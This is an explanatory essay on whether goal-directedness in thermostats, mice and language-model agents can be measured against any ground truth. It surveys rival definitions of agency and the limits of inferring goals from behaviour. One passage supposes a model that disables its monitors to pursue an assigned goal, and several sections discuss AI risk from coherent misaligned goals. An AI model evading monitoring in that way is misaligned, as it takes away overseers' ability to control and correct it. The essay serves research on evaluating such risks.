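# Ground truth for goal-directedness when definitions of agency disagree

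## What would count as ground truth for whether a system pursues a goal?

Goal-directedness is the extent to which a system's behaviour centres on bringing about some outcome. Philosophers usually treat it as one part of agency, the broader capacity to act. Over the past ten years, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have proposed several ways to measure it numerically, but nobody has an independently established answer to check any of these measurements against.

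Three systems serve as examples throughout. The first is a thermostat, which switches the heating on when the room falls below a set temperature and off when the room is warm enough. The second is a mouse that stands in the middle of a row of squares, with a piece of cheese at the left or right end, and runs toward the cheese. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds its measure around this mouse. The third is a language model (a program that generates text) with a task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, by giving it a text map of a small maze and telling it to reach a marked square, one move at a time.

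People readily say that the thermostat is trying to keep the room warm, that the mouse wants the cheese, and that the model is aiming for the square. Many would add that these claims are not all true, or not true in the same way, but it is harder to say how to find out.

### Cases where somebody can check

Ground truth is an independently established answer that researchers can check a measurement against. For example, a program that sorts photographs scores a point if it outputs "teapot" and the label that came with the photograph is also "teapot". The label itself may be wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and people then inspected them. An expert review that also covered unflagged photographs raised the estimated share of wrong labels in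 the test portion from 6% to closer to 20%. People could find these errors by looking at the photographs again.

The labels in ObjectNet, another collection, come from how the photographers took the pictures, so they do not depend on anyone recognising the object afterwards. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) points out that when a human checker rejects an ObjectNet label, the label may be right and the object may be unrecognisable in the photograph. The same paper measured its own checker's accuracy on 30 images whose true labels the researchers already knew. The checker gave a verdict on 29 images, got 86% of them right, and accepted 29% of the wrong labels.

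Medicine has stricter cases, such as the *PROMIS* study, in which men with suspected prostate cancer had an MRI scan and then a mapping biopsy, a thorough sampling of the prostate. Doctors had to conduct and report each test independently of the others. According to the review *Identification of Tumor-Specific MRI Biomarkers Using Machine Learning (ML)*, 576 men completed the whole sequence, and the scan had a sensitivity of 93%, meaning it detected 93% of the cancers the study was looking for. *The use of prostate MR for targeting prostate biopsies* reports a specificity of 41%, meaning the scan correctly cleared only 41% of the men without such a cancer. The ordinary ultrasound-guided biopsy, until then the standard test, found only 48% of the cancers, which could not have been learned from that biopsy alone.

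All of these percentages depend on the reference being independent of the test. A commentary on veterinary X-ray software, *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, objects to a study that treated the majority opinion as the right answer and included the software's own output among the opinions. Milder versions of this problem are common. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* reviewed 44 studies of software that looks for inflammation at the root of a tooth. In 33 of them, the reference was an expert's reading of the same image the software had received, so the reported accuracy measures agreement with a reader. For endometriosis, *The problem with the 'truth'* explains that doctors have historically used surgery as the reference, know its limitations, and now lack clarity about what the gold standard is.

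Ground truth is harder to establish for goal-directedness than for endometriosis. Doctors may doubt how well surgery finds the diseased tissue, but the tissue is there to be found. No equivalent of a mapping biopsy can show whether the mouse wants the cheese. Two observers can watch it run and agree that it does, but this only establishes agreement between observers. A neuroscientist could record from its brain, but would first have to decide which pattern of activity counts as having cheese as a goal, which is the question the recording was meant to answer.

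For the thermostat and the language model, we know what a person asked for, because someone set the dial or wrote the prompt. The measurement still has to establish whether the system pursues that goal. A model instructed to reach the square might get there because it tends to move right and the square happens to be on the right.

Psychologists call this sort of property a construct, meaning that researchers can't observe it directly and have to infer it from indicators. Intelligence is the usual example. The mouse's interest in cheese is another, inferred from the mouse's direction and speed. Two people who count the same left and right turns will get the same total, so the count is reliable. But *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) distinguishes reliability from construct validity, which is whether a measure captures what it is meant to.

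### Four questions that people run together

"Does it have a goal?" can mean at least four things:

1. Does the system have any goal at all?
2. Which goal does it have?
3. How strongly does it pursue that goal?
4. How able is it to reach it?

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) describes an old dispute about whether a thermostat has a goal at all. Writers such as John McCarthy and Daniel Dennett were willing to describe a thermostat as having goals and beliefs, whatever its internal workings, because the description helps predict what it does. Others, including Jerry Fodor, held that having a goal requires an internal representation of it.

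Few people doubt that the mouse has a goal, but it is hard to say which one. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether the mouse wants this particular piece of cheese or any piece, whether it intends to eat the cheese now or only secure it for later, and whether its goal might really be to stave off hunger. Inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour, addresses this problem. MacDermott and colleagues instead start from a candidate goal and ask to what extent the mouse behaves like something that pursues it. The mouse could therefore score equally high for cheese and for relief from hunger.

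The strength of a system's goal and its ability to achieve it are the hardest pair to tell apart. In Arghal and colleagues' maze, the language model made a best possible move 97% of the time on the smallest maps, which were seven squares by seven, and 79% of the time on maps of fifteen by fifteen. It is more likely that the bigger maps made the route harder to work out than that they made the model less set on reaching the square. Arghal and colleagues warn that consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of goal-directed behaviour. But the 79% figure alone isn't enough to determine which explanation is correct.

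### Policy, utility function and causal model

Most attempts to make these questions precise rely on three technical terms, and the mouse is simple enough to illustrate all of them.

A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which a system chooses actions given what it observes. "Run to the side where the cheese is" and "toss a coin" are both policies. In one of MacDermott and colleagues' worked examples, a mouse goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8. An observer can estimate the mouse's policy by putting it back on its square many times and counting how often it goes toward the cheese.

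A utility function represents a goal by assigning a number to each outcome. For the mouse, MacDermott and colleagues use +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A mouse that gets the cheese with probability 0.8 has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. A mouse that never misses scores 1, and one that chooses by coin toss scores 0. The scale is arbitrary, so +10 and −10 would represent the same goal, and larger numbers do not mean a stronger desire. The utility function is a hypothesis and cannot be found by counting what the mouse does.

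A causal model is a graph of variables in which arrows show what directly affects what. The mouse needs three variables: S for the side where the cheese lies, D for the direction the mouse takes, and T for whether it gets the cheese. S affects D, because the mouse notices where the cheese is, and S and D together determine T. The probability of any complete run is a product:

P(S, D, T) = P(S) × P(D | S) × P(T | S, D)

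The middle factor is the policy. Researchers can use the graph to calculate what an intervention would do. Suppose an experimenter carries the mouse to the left every time. The researchers then drop the middle factor and fix D at "left". The cheese is on the left in half the runs, so the mouse gets it half the time.

A mouse that runs freely and never misses gets the cheese every time it goes left, but carrying the mouse left brings cheese only half the time. The two rates differ because the free mouse's direction depends on where the cheese is. That dependence, the arrow from S (the cheese's location) to D (the mouse's direction), is a large part of what people mean by pursuing a goal.

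These terms also show why strength and ability are easy to confuse. Imagine a mouse with a cold that always runs to where it smells the cheese, but whose nose is right only 80% of the time. A second mouse has a perfect nose but walks the other way one time in five. Both go toward the cheese with probability 0.8, whichever side it is on. They have the same policy and the same expected utility, so counting their left and right turns can't tell them apart. Yet most people would call the first mouse determined but impaired, and the second able but half-hearted. To distinguish them, the experimenter has to change something, such as using a smellier cheese, which should help the first mouse and make no difference to the second.

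### Why anyone wants the measurement

Much of the demand for ground truth comes from arguments about the risks of AI. Many researchers worry that a very capable system could pursue a goal its makers did not intend. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) points out that this scenario assumes both a wrong objective and coherent pursuit of it over a long period. A system could instead fail in ways that serve no goal, more like an industrial accident.

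To see which kind of failure is more common, Hägele and colleagues asked models the same questions repeatedly and split their errors into bias, which repeats across attempts, and variance, which does not. In models from 2025 such as Claude Sonnet 4, variance made up a larger share of the errors as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. That is some evidence against steady pursuit of a goal, at least in those models. But bias can only be measured against a target, so the experimenters used tasks with known right answers, which they supplied. Consistently missing those answers would not show that a model is pursuing a target of its own.

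*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes removing goal-directedness from AI systems altogether. It argues that loss of control over a system depends on its intelligence, its means of acting on the world and its goals, so removing any one of these would avoid most of the risk. Developers who follow this plan will need a way to show that their system has no goals.

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, lists "goal-pursuing" among the model propensities that may be sources of large-scale risk. The same entry includes resistance to goal modification and "power-seeking". According to the Commission, the chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. Those that sign agree to consider whether a model is "goal-pursuing",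 but the code gives no test for this and doesn't define the term, although the chapter's glossary defines "deception" and "near miss".

Developers already make claims about whether their models pursue goals. Anthropic wrote that it did not believe Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, had "dangerous coherent goals" of the kind that would raise the risks under assessment. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The first general claim METR lists from that report is that models trained under the company's current practices are relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent and misaligned goals in the near future. Anthropic's evidence included simulated scenarios, studies of the model's internal workings and monitoring of its use. These methods are sensible, but how strongly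 a negative result counts against such a goal depends on how often they would miss one that was there, the figure that the mapping biopsy supplied for the prostate scan.

Arghal and colleagues state that there is "no established methodology for reliably attributing goals to agentic systems", and three problems make one hard to establish. First, researchers disagree about what they are looking for. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, prefer not to seek a canonical definition of agency and list goal-directedness as one of seven capacities, each a matter of degree. Second, behaviour is ambiguous. A mouse's run toward cheese fits many goals, and *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that inferring agency from outward behaviour alone is circular. Third, the answer may depend on the observer. *Agency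 Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) asks whether agency is a measurable property of a system or varies with commitments made beforehand, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure. On their view, a score measures how well a formal model fits the system, so someone who starts from a different model may get a different score for the same mouse.

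## Where do definitions of agency disagree?

Testing a measure of goal-directedness on clear cases requires a definition to decide which cases are clear. At least five kinds of definition are in use. Most define agency rather than goal-directedness, but each includes a condition for having a goal, and they already lead to different answers for a thermostat and a bacterium.

### Five definitions

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) bases his definition on prediction. An observer treats an object as a rational agent, works out which beliefs it ought to have given its situation and which desires it ought to have given its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further those desires. Dennett calls this strategy the intentional stance. An object is an intentional system if an observer can reliably predict much of its behaviour this way, and Dennett holds that this is all it means to have beliefs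 and desires. An observer can instead predict an object's behaviour from its physics, or from its design, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for.

Dennett doesn't count a lectern as a believer, even though saying that it wants to stay where it is correctly predicts that it will. The description adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose the desire to fit. He does count a thermostat, but only as the most degenerate case worth considering. Its mechanism could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say that its states are about heat. If engineers gave it a way to see people shivering, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel, its states would become harder to reinterpret. According to Dennett, real belief doesn't begin at any particular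 point as such abilities are added.

This leaves open how much predictive power is enough and what it should be compared with. A sufficiently clever Martian could predict people without the intentional stance, just as an engineer can predict a thermostat without it. Dennett answers that the Martian would miss something real. It could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers during an order for 500 shares of General Motors without noticing that countless other movements would have placed the same order. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter test, a "unity condition". An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers exactly those behaviours. Only the description "it wants food" does. A simple thermostat would presumably fail this test, since one mechanism accounts for everything it does.

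An older philosophical tradition, often called the standard theory of action, reserves agency for systems that act for reasons. Its modern form comes from Donald Davidson. Someone acts intentionally, for example, when her desire for milk and her belief that there is some in the fridge cause her to go there. Dennett counts beliefs and desires as present whenever they predict well, but the standard theory requires them to exist as states of the system and produce its behaviour. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2024) explains why the tradition also requires these states to belong to the person as a whole. Otherwise, calculations in the brain's motor system, which nobody can reflect on or experience, might count as reasons.

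Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), start from living things and set three conditions. An agent must mark itself off from its surroundings, without an observer to draw the line for it. It must actively shape its interaction with the environment. And it must do so according to norms or goals that come from its own organisation. They write the condition about shaping the interaction as follows, with S for the state of the agent and E for the state of the environment:

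dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

In the top two lines, agent and environment affect each other symmetrically under a set of background conditions Q. The last line breaks the symmetry because the agent changes part of those conditions for some period T. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it are subject to the same physics on the way down. But the diver's own muscles caused the change from standing on rock to falling, so only the dive is an action.

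Other examples meet some of the conditions but not all. A person with a Parkinson's tremor is an individual and the source of the movement, but the movement follows no norm. A kitten has a norm of its own, since it needs to stay warm, but when its mother warms it, the mother is the source of the activity. A bacterium that swims toward food under the control of its metabolism meets all three conditions. It has to keep repairing and feeding itself or it falls apart, so some situations are bad for it whatever an observer thinks.

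Dung prefers to profile a system's agency on five dimensions rather than give a yes-or-no verdict: goal-directedness, autonomy (acting without a prompt, and learning about the world), efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's help), planning, and intentionality (acting for reasons, as in the standard theory). Dung uses Dennett's test for minimal goal-directedness, which a chess engine passes but a pocket calculator fails because it doesn't keep seeking out any state. A system scores higher if it has separate representations of how valuable outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and uses both to choose. Chai and Railton use seven capacities, and give low but nonzero scores to a sponge larva that swims toward light and a robot vacuum cleaner that switches itself on when the floor is dusty.

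The remaining definition concerns how a system handles information. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Brett Kagan and colleagues sort systems into three classes. I is the input, R the response, t the time and ε random noise:

Class I: R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t)

Class II: R(t) = 𝒯[I(t)] + ε(t)

Class III: R_t = 𝒯_t[I_t] + ε_t, with 𝒯_{t+1} = 𝒢(𝒯_t, R_t)

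A Class I system only scales its input by a factor α, which may drift over time but never depends on the input. Anyone who knows α can therefore recover the input from the response, apart from the noise. A Class II system transforms its input by a fixed rule 𝒯 that cannot simply be reversed, and it may have a memory. In a Class III system, the rule itself changes in response to what the system has done. Kagan and colleagues hold that only Class III systems can be agents, but they do not claim that all of them are, so their hierarchy can show that a system is not an agent but cannot show that it is one.

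### Five systems, five sets of verdicts

The table applies each definition to five systems. Verdicts marked "stated" appear in the definition's own text. The rest are inferences from the definition, and some are debatable.

| Definition | Thermostat | Bacterium swimming toward food | Trained network, weights fixed | Network still learning | Language model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | Yes, barely (stated) | Yes, barely | Depends on the task: yes for chess, doubtful for sorting photographs | Depends on the task | Yes |
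| Acting for reasons | No | No | Probably not | Possibly, if it plans with a model of the world | Disputed |
| Self-maintenance with its own norms | No | Yes (stated) | No | No | No |
| Five-dimension profile | Low goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy | Minimal goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy (stated) | Some goal-directedness if it plays chess | Goal-directedness, autonomy and planning (stated for game-playing systems) | Some goal-directedness; autonomy and efficacy depend on its tools |
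| Information-processing class | Class I or II, so no (stated) | Probably Class III, so possibly | Class II, so no | Class III, so possibly | Class II or III, depending on the description |

The definitions disagree about every system. For example, Dennett's definition counts both the thermostat and the bacterium as agents, the standard theory counts neither, and Barandiaran and colleagues' definition counts only the bacterium.

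Several entries are inferred. Dennett accepts a chess-playing computer, which in 1981 was not a trained network, but his reasoning applies to trained networks too. For the standard theory, the entry on learning networks follows Dung, who thinks it conceivable that some current or near-future systems have the flexible, combinable beliefs the theory requires. These would be reinforcement learning systems, which learn from rewards and, in this case, also model how their environment responds. The bacterium probably reaches Class III because its receptors adjust their own sensitivity, and Kagan and colleagues built their simulated Class III device to imitate that kind of adjustment.

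Barandiaran and colleagues don't discuss language models, but they don't count systems as agents if they only satisfy norms set from outside. Their example is optimising an externally fixed function, which covers most of machine learning. Dung does discuss language models without tools, and grants them the goal of predicting text accurately but no efficacy, because they only produce text for someone else to act on. Dung also notes that ChatGPT does nothing until someone sends it a prompt. A model with tools, or with a program that carries out its moves in a maze, would score higher on efficacy, even if its weights were identical to those of a model without them.

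### Which class is a thermostat in?

Of the five definitions, Kagan and colleagues' hierarchy comes closest to a laboratory test. It lists "classical on/off thermostats" under Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" under Class II. This is odd because engineers use "bang-bang" for any controller that switches between two extremes, which normally includes the on/off kind.

An ordinary on/off thermostat does not fit the equations for Class I, because the exact temperature cannot be inferred from its response. If it turns the heating on below 20 degrees, it responds the same way at 12 degrees as at 19. The thermostat applies a threshold, and the text names thresholding as something the Class II rule 𝒯 can do. Yet the text also describes a thermostat as first-order, even one that adjusts its threshold.

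The simulated thermostat does fit Class I, but only because temperature doesn't control it. Its on/off signal is

s(t) = H[sin(2πf_s t + φ)]

where H is 1 when the sine is positive and 0 when it is negative, f_s is the frequency and φ the starting point of the cycle. The device multiplies its input by one number while s is 1 and by another while s is 0. The signal runs on its own clock, independently of the input. That is a timer.

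Memory doesn't settle the classification either. Many thermostats switch on and off at different temperatures, to stop the boiler from starting and stopping every few seconds. If the heating comes on at 19 degrees and goes off at 21, then at 20 degrees it is on when the room is warming up and off when the room is cooling down. The thermostat therefore has to remember one bit about its own state, which Class II allows and Class I forbids. A modeller who leaves out the gap between the two temperatures gets a device without memory. If the thermostat also adjusts its switching temperatures based on how its earlier responses worked out, the Class III equations fit it.

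For the thermostat this makes little difference, because Classes I and II both fall short of agency. The border between Class II and Class III matters more, and it has the same weakness. The simulated Class II device is an ideal memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it received in the past. Its internal state changes constantly, but it does so according to a constant formula, so Kagan and colleagues count the rule as fixed. Their Class III device is a memristor with two additional quantities, one that adjusts how strongly it takes in the signal and one that shifts the baseline. These quantities change more slowly, but they also follow constant formulas. If they were counted as internal states, a single fixed rule could describe the whole device, which would put it in Class II without any change to the device itself.

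The devices do behave differently in the simulations. When the researchers fed a smooth, repeating wave into each device and plotted the output against the input, the thermostat's points stayed on two fixed lines, the plain memristor traced the same loop repeatedly, and the adaptive memristor traced a loop that gradually moved. When the input jumped between positive and negative values, the thermostat's output followed at once, the plain memristor's lagged by a constant amount, and the adaptive memristor's lagged by a growing amount. These are properties of the devices under those inputs, and anyone could repeat the measurements. But the two memristors differ in the plots because the adaptive one has a slow memory in addition to a fast one, and whoever writes the equations decides whether a slow memory counts as a change of rule.

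Whether a language model agent can count as an agent under this scheme depends on how the modeller describes it. Its weights usually stay fixed while it works, but everything it writes becomes part of the text it reads before its next step. If the modeller treats that text as memory, the system applies one fixed rule and belongs in Class II, so it cannot be an agent. If the modeller treats the weights and the accumulated text together as the rule applied to the next observation, each response changes the rule, and the system reaches Class III. Kagan and colleagues list recurrent neural networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next, under Class III without saying whether the weights must still be changing, though a recurrent network with frozen weights looks much more like the plain memristor.

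Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own equations, where it is often "a matter of choice for the modeler" whether a change counts as shaping the interaction or as part of it. Kagan and colleagues, by contrast, reject the claim in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that agency depends on a frame of reference, because agency would then no longer be an objective feature of a system. However, their own classes still seem to need such a frame.

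### What the definitions disagree about

One dispute is whether agency comes in degrees. For Barandiaran and colleagues, a system either is an agent or is not, although they allow that norms can be stronger or weaker. Dennett and Dung treat agency as a matter of degree. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports on a symposium of philosophers and AI researchers. There, Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, proposed levels instead: minimal agency, then intentional agency with beliefs and desires, then rational agency, which includes revising those beliefs and desires in light of reasons. Sebo advised against asking whether AI systems are "really" agents.

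With a yes-or-no definition of agency, ground truth is one correct label for each system, whereas Dung's profile requires several separate answers and may not produce an overall ranking. For example, a bacterium acts on the physical world without help, while a game-playing program plans further ahead but acts only inside a game. Dung does not assume that two such systems can always be ranked by agency, so giving each a single score would require a further argument about how to weigh the dimensions.

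A second dispute is about whether attributing goals to a system requires evidence of how it works inside. Dennett thinks a system has goals if attributing goals to it predicts its behaviour well. He treats the existence of matching structures in the brain as a separate hypothesis, plausible but unproven. Barandiaran and colleagues want evidence about how a system is organised. So do Kagan and colleagues, who point out that outcomes can hide a capacity, as when the best poker player loses because of bad cards. Kagan and colleagues' own simulations still classify devices by their outputs, but unlike casual observers, the experimenters chose the inputs. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also relies on intervention, and proposes tests to separate systems that merely appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a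 goal.

The definitions disagree about what role learning plays in agency and whether it must be ongoing. Dung counts planning toward agency only if the system has learned which steps lead to which results, but that learning can be over. Kagan and colleagues require a rule that is still changing, which they distinguish from learning in the usual sense because a device can adjust itself without any reward or target. Dennett requires neither past learning nor a changing rule. Kenton and colleagues, who define agents causally, ask whether a system would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

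Suppose an engineer stops a network's training between two moves. Under the information-processing definition, the network may then drop from Class III to Class II. Its weights are the same, so its next move is the one it would have made anyway, and any measure that scores individual moves would give it the same score before and after training stopped. Neither result is a mistake, because the score describes how the network chooses and the class describes whether its way of choosing can still change.

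Definitions also disagree about whether an agent's goals must be its own. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, another speaker at the symposium, argued that AI systems interact and adapt but are not agents in the philosophical sense, because someone else assigned their goals. Clémence Bergerot applied three criteria much like those of Barandiaran and colleagues to reinforcement learning and found rudimentary versions of all three, though designers set the goals and the system's boundaries. Chai and Railton agree that people mostly set the goals of current AI systems, but still describe these systems as agents that are free to choose sub-goals and plans. Sebo warned against holding AI to a stricter standard than humans, whose biology and upbringing also shape what they want.

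For a safety evaluation, a goal's origin seems to matter less than its effects. A model that pursued an assigned goal by disabling its monitors would be dangerous even if the goal were in no sense its own. A developer who adopted Barandiaran and colleagues' definition could truthfully report that such a model was not an agent, but that finding would not show whether the model was dangerous. Barandiaran and colleagues meant their definition to guide research into how agency arises in simple systems.

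That definition does not require an agent to be alive, although Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient for agency, at least where an organism has to regulate its interactions. The processes that sustain one another could be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity, habits or social practices. Tomczyk's *I Act Therefore I Live?* uses this to argue that groups of people and combinations of humans and machines can be autonomous agents. Tomczyk thinks a definition based on intentions cannot show this. Other researchers think that having a body matters, or at least being physically involved with the world. Facal reports that participants at the symposium returned to this question repeatedly without reaching consensus.

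### Intuitions as data

Without a ground truth, people who define agency test their definitions on cases where they expect readers to agree. Barandiaran and colleagues rely on the judgement that a dive is an action and a tremor is not. They argue that their three conditions are together sufficient for agency because they find it very difficult to imagine a system that meets all three and is not an agent. They also expect that new models and experiments may force them to revise the definition.

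AI safety researchers have used the same method quite deliberately, treating intuitions as philosophy's counterpart to experimental data. A definition should agree with them in simple and obvious cases, and needs a good reason to depart from any of them. Combing through earlier writing, these researchers arrived at a list of tests for definitions of goal-directedness:

- Not every conceivable utility function should count as a goal.
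- Describing a system by its goal should improve predictions, and more so the more goal-directed it is.
- A goal-directed system should adapt when its environment changes.
- It should take account of long-term consequences.
- The more goal-directed it is, the more efficiently it should approach its goal, though it needs only a minimum of actual success.

The tests help catch definitions that are too loose. For example, the lectern perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever it happens to do and 0 to everything else. The first test on the list rules out such functions. But the list also shows where the data conflict. Concern for long-term consequences appears almost only in work on AI risk, where researchers worry about systems with large, distant aims. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese a second away shows no such concern, but few people would conclude that its behaviour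 is less directed at getting the cheese.

The thermostat is a harder case. Kagan and colleagues object that some rival definitions would count a sufficiently complex thermostat as an agent, though most people would not call it a true agent. Dennett knows that people react this way and includes the thermostat anyway. Some AI researchers define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A thermostat does not search, so their definition and Dennett's are incompatible if both are accounts of goal-directedness. Both sides agree on everything the thermostat does, so there is nothing further to check that would settle the disagreement.

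People resolve such conflicts in different ways. Dung accepts the uncomfortable result that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have diminished agency because they lack efficacy, even though they score high on everything else. Barandiaran and colleagues offer a definition of minimal agency that they don't expect to fit every legitimate use of the word. Others in AI safety prefer to choose a definition by its purpose. They look for a property that makes the standard arguments about AI risk work, and if no property does, they conclude that the arguments are wrong. The advantage of this approach is that they can reject a definition for reasons other than discomfort with its results. But it also ties the definition to those arguments, so a biologist who studies bacteria has no reason to adopt it.

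The method is even weaker for language models. People formed their intuitions about goals on humans and other animals, in which wanting something, planning for it and persisting after a setback usually go together. Measurement would have to establish, among other things, whether they also go together in a language model, so an intuition based on assuming they do is poor evidence. Intuitions are more reliable in extreme cases. All five definitions exclude the lectern and include an adult human, but a measure could classify both correctly and still give a language model almost any score.

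## Why can behaviour alone not show what a system is aiming at?

A researcher who distrusts intuitions about goals could watch a system and try to work out which goal would explain its choices. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts this under assumptions that favour the observer, who knows every state the system can be in, every action it can take, and how likely each action is to lead to each new state. In the simplest version, the observer also knows the system's whole policy, so further watching would add nothing. The observer has to infer only the reward function, which gives a number to each state or action. The system's utility is the sum of these numbers over time, with later ones usually counting for less.

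Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the system behaves optimally and characterised all the reward functions that would make its policy optimal. A great many reward functions can fit the same policy, a problem they call degeneracy.

### A goal for every behaviour

Anyone can fit a reward function to a given policy by giving 1 point for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else. No other policy can earn more, so the policy is optimal for that function. This works even for systems that hardly anyone would credit with a goal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* mentions a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, which could be described as its goal, and a rock, which could be described as having the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock.

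A reward function that is zero everywhere also fits every policy. All policies then earn a total of zero, so they tie for best. Ng and Russell's condition for a policy π to be optimal leads to the same result:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every action a

R lists the reward for each state, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward shrinks with each step of delay. P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the policy π and under action a. (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the system can expect from each state if it follows its policy. The inequality therefore means that the system would not gain in any state by taking a instead of the action its policy chooses. If R is zero in every state, the left side is zero and the inequality holds for any π.

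Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Rescaling all the rewards doesn't affect behaviour, and neither does adding the same bonus to every state. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) compares rescaling to counting in cents instead of dollars.

In another of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest route to a square x. Perhaps only x has a reward, or perhaps another square, y, has a smaller one, and the agent passes through y whenever a shortest route to x goes that way. Both reward functions fit everything the agent does in this maze, but they could lead to different behaviour if someone moved the walls.

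### Three mice that make the same moves

People don't pursue their rewards perfectly, and their mistakes are often systematic. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) therefore divides a policy π into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains everything about how well the system pursues its reward, including any biases.

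Take a mouse that always runs to the cheese. At least three splits fit it:

| Split | Reward for cheese | Reward for no cheese | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent cheese-seeker | +1 | −1 | Picks the direction with the highest reward |
| Incompetent cheese-avoider | −1 | +1 | Picks the direction with the lowest reward |
| Routine without a goal | 0 | 0 | Ignores the reward and goes left if the cheese is on the left, right if it is on the right |

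All three predict the same moves, so counting left and right turns can't separate them. New environments can't separate the cheese-seeker from the cheese-avoider either. The avoider's two minus signs cancel out in every maze, so it always takes the same route as the seeker.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy when given that reward function. This is because a planner may ignore its reward function and always output the same policy. The mouse might therefore want silence or a warmer room, and have a planner that is very bad at getting either.

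Opposite goals can also fit the same behaviour when the planner is sensible, unlike the cheese-avoider's. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which he can beat only if he has the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and believe, given the odds, that her hand is better, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, given his confidence, that he has the tens. In practice, someone could learn more about her goal by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people already rely on many assumptions when they interpret one another.

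### Does the simplest explanation win?

An obvious response is to choose the simplest split that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity K of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Anyone who has a split can compute the policy from it, by applying the planner to the reward function. The policy therefore needs a program that is at most slightly longer:

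K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a small constant

Anyone who has the policy can in turn produce the routine without a goal, by adding a reward function of zero and a planner that ignores it:

K(routine) ≤ K(π) + a small constant

Together, these inequalities mean that the routine is at most slightly more complex than any other split that fits, including the true one. The same holds for a planner that greedily maximises a reward for following its own policy. Negating both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program, so a split and its opposite are about equally complex.

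The proof depends on the constants being small, and their size depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true split has a one-character program and all the others have enormous ones. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring short programs for basic operations such as applying a planner or reversing a sign. They also assume that the observer knows the whole policy. They had humans in mind, and the theorem has little force for a mouse with two possible moves, because every split fits into a few lines and the constants may be larger than the differences in program length between the splits.

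This shows that simplicity doesn't favour the true split over some bad ones. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any split people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the simplest ones, so preferring simplicity would lead us away from the reasonable ones. Their arguments are mostly qualitative. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can influence how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include the size of every such bias. People also disagree about which choices are biased.

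A good objection to the conjecture is that a split into a planner and a reward function can be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate the behaviour. If a person's behaviour really does come from a planner working on a reward function, the shortest program for it may well contain both. The argument for the conjecture would also count against relying on simplicity in physics, where one could always replace the laws of nature with a single law that lists everything that ever happens, yet few physicists would give up on simplicity for that reason.

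However, the objection doesn't help with opposite goals, because an observer of the mouse wants to know the sign of the reward, whereas two minus signs that cancel out in a law of physics make no difference to anyone.

Other measures of simplicity don't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, but the routine takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude the routine, but would still allow a mixture that follows a routine in half of all situations and collects points for obeying its own policy in the other half.

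### Assumptions about goals and mistakes

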